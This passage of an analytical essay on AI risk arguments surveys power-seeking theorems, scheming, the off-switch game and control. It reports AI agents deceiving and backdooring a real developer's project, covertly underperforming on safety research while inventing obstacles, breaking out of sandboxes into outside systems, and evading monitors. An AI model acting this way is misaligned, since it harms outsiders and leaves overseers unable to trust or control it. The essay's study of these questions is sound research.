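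The rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these, the 10 goes to shutdown, and in the other 18 it goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Any four different numbers would give the same split, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular set of rewards.

Turner and his colleagues measure power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shutdown outcome is worth an average of 1/2, while the best of the running system's three outcomes is worth an average of 3/4. The running system therefore has more power by this measure.

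The best course of action is not guaranteed by definition to favor power, since seeking power can take an agent out of its way. In a counterexample in the paper's appendix, one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is not the best choice for more of the possible goals. The tendency to seek power comes from the structure of certain environments, including many in which shutdown closes off most of the options.

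The example also makes staying switched on look more sinister than it needs to be. The AI doesn't have to deceive or harm anyone, and the three outcomes could be three different crossword puzzles. Predicting a takeover requires also assuming that people are trying to shut the system down and that resisting them is worth the effort.

### Whether training draws goals at random

Skeptics object that developers don't assign goals at random. Yampolskiy's list of skeptical arguments includes a version of this objection, that an AI is not drawn at random from the space of possible minds. Developers train a system for particular purposes, and they can penalize it for resisting shutdown.

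The example changes a good deal if the random rewards are still drawn from between 0 and 1, but a fixed penalty is subtracted from the reward for every outcome that the system reaches by staying on against people's wishes.

| Penalty for resisting shutdown | Share of cases where resisting is best, 3 outcomes | With 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
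| 0.75 | 8% | 24% |

A large enough penalty makes resistance unusual, even for a system with many options. But the table describes a trained system that applies the penalty in every situation. A system that learned to avoid resisting only where resistance was punished may still behave as in the first row elsewhere.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind examined this possibility in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that the system learns one of the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the system will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can. This is a better argument for concern than the original theorem because it takes account of training. A skeptic can still object that training could strongly favor some of these goals, such as "do what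 the user asked", over others that fit the same rewards.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw of desires. He finds that an agent with random desires would tend to keep those desires and to favor choices that leave less to chance or offer more options later. Staying on often offers more options later, which is why the shutdown example works. But he finds no separate tendency toward self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He thinks this gives Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

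David Thorstad raises five problems for such theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. Elsewhere he distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that an AI would actually pursue power, and pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but hardly anyone robs banks to get it. People who worry about AI will answer that conscience and fear of prison restrain humans. That is true, but then the danger depends on what training puts in place of a conscience, which no theorem about random goals can settle.

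Turner himself has become critical of how people use his result. The theorem describes policies that are optimal for a given reward, and training doesn't produce those. It is best read as an answer to LeCun's claim that a system without a survival instinct has no reason to avoid being switched off. The theorem shows that a system would have such a reason for many goals, but not how often real systems would act on it.

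### Two senses of intelligence

According to Swoboda and colleagues, hardly any academic papers develop a systematic case against existential risk from AI. One exception they name is *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who say the usual argument for this risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In the prediction that machines will leave people behind and escape their control, the word means general intelligence, the whole range of what human minds can do. But it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, in the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

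According to Müller and Cannon, the argument fails with either kind of intelligence. Human intelligence includes thinking about goals, so a person who spends years collecting bottle caps can wonder whether it's worthwhile and stop. A machine with general intelligence could do the same, and so might not hold on to an absurd goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep such a goal forever, but then we no longer have the reason for expecting it to surpass us at everything.

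I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine seems to include reflection. The objection is weaker against a machine that can think about its goals without being motivated by its conclusions. A swindler, for example, may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. People also judge their goals by other things they care about, and a machine would have to judge its goals by whatever values it already had.

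Instrumental intelligence may also be dangerous enough for Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't require systems that surpass people at everything. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage. Their paper is therefore a stronger objection to Bostrom's argument about superintelligence than to Carlsmith's six premises.

### Counting arguments

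An AI with goals its developers would reject might behave well during training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimates the chance of this at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to do it.

Carlsmith considers an argument that AI systems may scheme, meaning that they play along during training in order to pursue their own goals later. Very few goals are exactly the ones developers intended, but a huge variety of long-term goals would give a system a reason to play along, since it has to get through training before it can pursue them. If all these goals lead to equally good performance, training seems more likely to produce a scheming system than one with the intended goals. Carlsmith doesn't trust this argument enough to treat every goal as equally likely, but he gives some weight to a looser version,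 in which the number of goals that could lead to scheming makes it hard to dismiss.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks almost never do well on new data. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs and is given ten it hasn't seen. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label those ten, all compatible with the training data, and only one is completely right. If each were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But networks regularly do well on new photographs, because training doesn't choose evenly among everything that fits the data.

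Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming is very unlikely to arise by itself, with a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't support a figure that low. If counting provides no evidence, one reason to expect scheming is gone, but the photographs don't show that the chance is one in a thousand. To get that figure, one has to assume from the start that scheming is an odd and specific prediction that needs its own evidence.

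Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training favors simple solutions, and a count that gives simple ones more weight correctly predicts that networks will recognize cats they haven't seen before. Applying such a count to scheming requires knowing whether a schemer is a simple solution. A long-term goal may take little to specify ("make as much money as possible" is short), and a system with that goal can then reason its way to cooperative behavior. But a schemer has to keep repeating that reasoning, which takes computation that a system with the intended goal wouldn't need. Nobody knows how to measure either effect in a modern model, so experiments on the models themselves are more informative than further counting.

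### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to cybersecurity work, on a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag. The model also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

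In the most serious run, the agent spent 34 hours trying to plant malware in a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise, and a project whose name matched a keyword led it to a developer unconnected to AISI. It planned to hide malicious code in the developer's software, wait for a machine inside the exercise to install the update, and then take over that machine. The plan could not have worked, because no machine in the exercise used the software.

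The agent submitted a real bug fix with the malware hidden inside. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the project history to remove the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for the code. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. The developer rejected the code anyway, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

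AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned against treating them as independent breaches, because one Mythos 5 agent carried out most of them.

LeCun could point out that nothing in the incident looks like a wish to dominate, since the agent was pursuing the flag as instructed. But it used deception, false identities and pressure on a stranger to get it, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and these are small-scale forms of power. An AI can therefore do something hostile without having hostile drives. The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI would develop a long-term goal of its own, and it gives no sign that Mythos 5 wanted power beyond what the exercise seemed to require.

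### Setup and role play

One skeptical interpretation is that the models attacked real targets because of how the test was designed. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, left the internet connection open on purpose, and hadn't told the models not to use it. The programmer Simon Willison therefore found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI conceded that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record.

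This explains why nothing stopped the agent sooner, but not why it chose that route. Comparisons between models suggest that the setup is only part of the reason. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

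Another reading is that the agent was playing a role. Almost everything in a capture-the-flag exercise is staged, and Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas". AISI wasn't sure at first how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the agent thought the developer was a character in a game, the attack rested on a factual mistake and is weak evidence of what the model would do to someone it believed was real.

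Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this reading for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

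After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it did so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit ban therefore changed its behavior far more than the information about harm did. This gives some support to the view that instructions can keep AI in line, although the model should not have violated such a plain instruction at all.

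This finding counts somewhat against Mitchell's hope, and perhaps against Müller and Cannon. Mythos 5 could make the right moral judgment when asked, but the judgment had no visible effect on what it did. Most of the other models behaved similarly to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded, however. When the models were asked only whether the developer was real, just three still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

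Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 said it thought the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers. All 15 favored the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue, whereas honest confusion should also produce some mistakes in the other direction.

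The role-play reading therefore explains the original run better than it explains the replays. A weaker version could still be true, because the replays really were simulations and a model might have noticed this in ways its written reasoning didn't reveal. If so, its claim that the developer was simulated was correct for the wrong reasons. Even then, a system that decides people are fictional whenever they are in its way would be dangerous outside a test.

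To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated exercises that offered a similar temptation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
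| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it couldn't see how to proceed. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before the exercise ended, so its 8% may be too low.

The skeptical reading is strongest for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real person. Mythos 5 wrote this in fewer than 10% of its runs, so the same explanation applies to few of its attacks.

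The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 seems to support LeCun's view that engineers will notice such faults and fix them, but the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in just 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models recognized much more often that they might be in such a test, and a model that recognizes this may behave better only because of it.

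The cases outside AISI's tests give both sides some support. Anthropic found four similar incidents, all in evaluations by a single partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude had been connected by mistake. An automated review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts found no others as serious, so such behavior seems to be rare and to occur mostly in hacking exercises. But Anthropic also describes an unstaged case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him reverse his rejection of its code. Because the owner of such an agent writes its standing instructions, one case can't show how much of the hostility came from the model.

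### Covert underperformance

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of a less obvious kind of misbehavior. Its researchers had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, was stuck for days until the researchers switched to a different model.

They then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

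| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra expressed some ethical unease but neither refused nor recorded a decision to hold back. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. These results fit an innocent explanation fairly well. Safety research often involves work that looks bad, such as training a model to evade a monitor, and Astra may have learned to be wary of anything that resembles misuse.

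Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that several people close to the research saw the underperformance as reluctance. Marcus Williams, who described the findings, saw no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said it was "more like the model is uncomfortable" than engaged in a grand scheme. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, thought the tasks were close to what models learn to refuse, but not close enough for an open refusal.

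Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. This seems right, and roon agreed that the behavior was a misalignment. The dispute is about motive. OpenAI searched many of Astra's internal reasoning records and found no sign that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI acknowledges that such a search would miss a motive that never appears in the reasoning.

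The result is evidence both for and against Carlsmith's third premise. During AI safety research, Astra did something its makers hadn't intended and didn't disclose it. But it gained nothing by doing so, and the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't predict that an AI would be reluctant to do some research tasks. The study supports the claim that training produces unintended behavior far more than the claim that this behavior tends toward seeking power.

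The gap's growth during training is the hardest finding to explain away. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful behavior, and reached six points by the end. In certain tests, one automated grader also rated covert withholding above both open refusal and full help, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause. Whatever the cause, the developers had trained the behavior into a model without intending to, so LeCun's point that nobody would build in a bad drive on purpose offers little reassurance.

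### Loose use of mental terms

Words such as "believed", "uncomfortable" and "motivated" suggest a mind with intentions, and skeptics doubt that the experiments justify them. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI itself, make this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers were quick to see human abilities in their animals, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers' signs.

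Some definitions in the field are open to this criticism. In a 2025 study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo measured "covert actions", defined as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information, and found them in models from three companies. But it is much easier to observe that information is missing than to show that a model left it out deliberately, so calling the behavior deliberate assumes much of what the experiment should test.

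The AISI investigation is open to the same complaint when it describes Mythos 5's thinking as "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks and call their evidence about the causes relatively indirect. They also rely heavily on the model's own written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

Their main results do not depend on the vocabulary. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given, which an observer can check by watching what the model does. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs after it had information that the target was a real outsider. Astra completed fewer items when only the labels had changed. Both studies compare conditions and models, as Summerfield and colleagues would want, and neither relies on a single remarkable transcript.

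A September report from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is closer to the old ape research. He complained that Astra "hates" him, because it made subtle mistakes in videos about AI risk but produced about 20 usable videos in an hour for a youth arts charity. OpenAI's experiment later made it more believable that the framing of a task can affect the quality of Astra's work, but it did not support his claim that Astra hates him.

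## Doubts about control, in both directions

An AI system with bad goals could do only limited damage if people could always stop it. Many AI risk skeptics doubt that people would lose control, because people build the machines, supply their electricity and can switch them off. Other people, whom Yampolskiy calls AI safety skeptics, doubt that anyone could keep control of a very capable AI. The first group would give premise 5 a lower probability than Carlsmith's 40%, and the second would give it a higher one.

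### The checkpoints argument

Pinker gave the shortest version of the case for trusting people to stay in control. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that we can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, and that the way to deal with it is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues call this line of thought the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It grants that superintelligence may arrive and may have goals that conflict with ours. They reconstruct the rest as follows:

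1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it runs on, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions at these points.

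Much of the second premise comes from a 2023 *Noema* essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They point out that AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centers. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could manage without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and people could reconsider at many points before then. Richards and his co-authors accept that an AI in control of weapons could kill many people, but it would first need access to the weapons, which people could refuse.

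In 2016 Eric Schmidt expressed doubt that AI could drive humans extinct, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mostly because of what malicious people might do with it.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a pessimist could accept all three premises and still expect people to waste every chance to intervene. The argument supports a lower estimate of the risk only if people are likely to notice the danger and act on it.

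Having several checkpoints for stopping a dangerous AI helps a great deal if they fail independently. With five checkpoints and an 80% chance of stopping the AI at each, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a single cause could make them all fail. If there is a 10% chance that an AI hides its aims from everyone, or that competition makes stopping unthinkable, the overall risk is at least 10% however many checkpoints there are.

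### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues think the remaining checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists. It would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into computer systems. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause serious harm.

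This argument is convincing for a machine that has all those abilities, but it includes them in the definition of superintelligence, so it won't persuade a skeptic who doubts that intelligence brings such power. An AI could also be far better than people at hacking and still need them to repair power stations, and the off switch would be more useful against that kind of system.

The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is less reassuring than Richards and his co-authors suggest. An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but it could still permanently disempower them, much as farmers need their cows but still control them.

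Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. It works only if people can recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to build it. Recognizing the danger is difficult because models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for interpreting their inner workings can give plausible but false explanations. Agreeing is also difficult, since each company has a commercial reason to play down the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused.

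### "AI is easy to control"

Belrose and Pope, who rejected the counting argument for scheming, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% in their late 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. Their main reason is that developers have far more influence over an AI than anyone has over another person. Parents and governments keep most people reasonably well behaved without being able to see or edit their brains. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, and training adjusts those connections directly to improve the network's behavior. Developers can also run the same network through thousands of variations of a situation, or return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong.

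Belrose and Pope also expect AI to learn human values early. Ordinary text is full of moral judgments, and even fairly weak language models can predict what most people would consider wrong. A model would therefore understand our values before it was capable of elaborate deception.

Critics replied that reading a network's connections is very different from understanding them. Someone with an animal's complete DNA sequence still might not be able to tell whether the animal bites. Developers may also reward the wrong behavior in training. And even if AI is easy to control, someone may choose to release a system without controls.

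The replays of the Mythos 5 attack support the critics who doubt that knowing human values is enough to make a model follow them. But if the much lower attack rate of Mythos 5.1 is a real improvement, it is the kind of correction Belrose and Pope had in mind.

### The off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used a model they called the off-switch game to show that a machine can lose its reason to resist being switched off if it is unsure what people want.

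In the game, a machine considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or propose it and let a person decide whether to switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the person, but only the person knows whether this action is good. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

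- Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows a good action and stops a bad one.

The machine does better by 4 if it leaves the person in control of the switch. Nobody has to program it to be obedient, because the person has information it needs.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good. If *p* is the probability it assigns to that, acting alone is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p*. When *p* is at least one half, deferring is better by 10(1 − *p*). A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring, so even a short delay would be enough reason not to defer.

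People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth only 10(*p* − *e*). This is better than acting alone only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the person has to be wrong less often than the machine expects to be.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a person who is never wrong | Deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
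|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the machine is 99% confident, it would overrule a person who is wrong 10% of the time. This would be sensible if its confidence were justified, but a machine that is badly mistaken about what people want can be just as confident. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which programmers' errors in such a system lead it to ignore a shutdown command. The off switch is there because programmers may make mistakes, but those mistakes can also stop it from working.

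The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to do what is good for the person. A machine whose goal is a high test score has no reason to consult someone who might forbid it to cheat. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give a good answer to the claim that every goal-directed machine must resist shutdown, because they describe one that wouldn't. They don't explain how to train such a machine.

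### Impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy thinks nobody will manage to build a fully controllable superintelligence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that people can't predict exactly what a smarter system will do, can't fully understand its explanations, and can't be sure that its program is free of errors, because the tools for checking it may contain errors too.

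He also argues that there is a trade-off between control and safety. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. A car with a little more discretion pulls over when it is safe. A third guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives on to a rest stop. A fourth doesn't wait for orders and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger needs exercise. Each car makes better use of its own judgment than the one before and leaves less of the decision to the passenger.

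Yampolskiy adds that under explicit control, the order "Disobey!" creates a paradox, because the car can obey it only by disobeying. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order. But no dog or soldier can follow that order either, and people mainly need an AI to follow orders such as "stop". Several of his other arguments also rule out only perfect control. For example, a beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can still close the program.

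In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors published *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, which argues mathematically that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and does something harmful if P ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

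The proof is correct, but it concerns a single checker that has to be right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. Anyone can verify that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know", and developers could refuse to run anything it didn't approve. By the same reasoning, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it would crash an airplane. Engineers still certify autopilots, because they write the software so that it can be checked.

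Nobody writes a language model that way, and there is no mathematical definition of harm to check one against. These are serious obstacles to proving that such a model is safe, but they are practical ones that don't depend on Turing's theorem. The theorem applies to simple programs as much as to superintelligent ones, so it gives no special reason to fear superintelligent ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

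In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

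Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised without permission, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Some agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part. At least one had doubts but went ahead after getting permission from another agent that had no authority to give it.

The incident is mixed evidence on Schmidt's question of whether people would notice. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorized activity in late May. But the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and made it public on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, about a week after the break-in.

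Once people understood what was happening, they could stop it. OpenAI halted the tests, and OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. No leading company had done as much in response to the 2023 letter, so an accident may be more effective than a warning at getting companies to pause. But OpenAI took these steps only after the agents had broken into another company.

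Politicians also responded. On July 23, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. Mowshowitz describes a later Senate hearing on rogue AI, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and a lawsuit against OpenAI. Carlsmith had expected accidents to prompt this kind of reaction. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

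Many security professionals saw the incident as plain negligence. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objects to describing it with phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", which make software sound like a person. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with the security professionals. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that known methods would have prevented the attack and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

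OpenAI's own findings support them. When the company gave its models the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This second finding deserves some caution, because OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitors in its review, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

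These results count against the view that control is already impossible, but they don't show that it is secure. If safeguards reduced the rate of dangerous behavior from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that ran a million tasks would still have about 100 cases. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that concentrating on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and may have the same motivations.

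The test seems to have encouraged the agents to persist. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up. In terms of the off-switch game, stopping was worth nothing to them, while continuing might still earn a reward. OpenAI now plans to reward models more widely for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

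That may not be enough. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. OpenAI found that the agents were trying to satisfy a check that its version of the test didn't include, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

The investigation also had limits that an AI safety skeptic would consider significant. Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to analyze the records. They don't believe this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it.

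Kapoor and Narayanan are only "cautiously optimistic" about more capable agents. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In 2026 AI as Normal Technology still rejects the idea that the incidents are mainly a crisis of alignment, but says that control is not a solved problem and will require new research, better tools and changes in how companies are run. Those improvements would have to come quickly. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Annual growth thus rose from less than threefold to more than fivefold.

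### How much monitors can see

Most of the checkpoints depend on someone noticing that an AI is misbehaving. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works), or both.

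In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

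One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its reasoning, and measured difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A monitor that reads only written reasoning could miss whatever a model works out without writing it down.

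Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so its undetected escapes were at most about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. A newer model, whose developer AISI didn't name, had a rate of 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required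 the most complex actions.

These figures count against relying on people to notice in time, but they don't show that oversight is impossible. How much a monitor protects depends heavily on what people do when it raises an alarm. Suppose an AI has to escape notice five times to do serious damage, and people shut it down at the first alarm. Or suppose nobody acts on the alarms and the AI can try ten times. If the attempts are independent, its chances are as follows.

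| Chance that one attempt goes unnoticed | Five unnoticed attempts in a row | At least one unnoticed attempt in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.008% | 80% |
| 45% | 1.8% | 99.7% |

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an AI that found a blind spot in the monitor could use it again. It might also behave differently when it suspects someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after they were told about a monitor.

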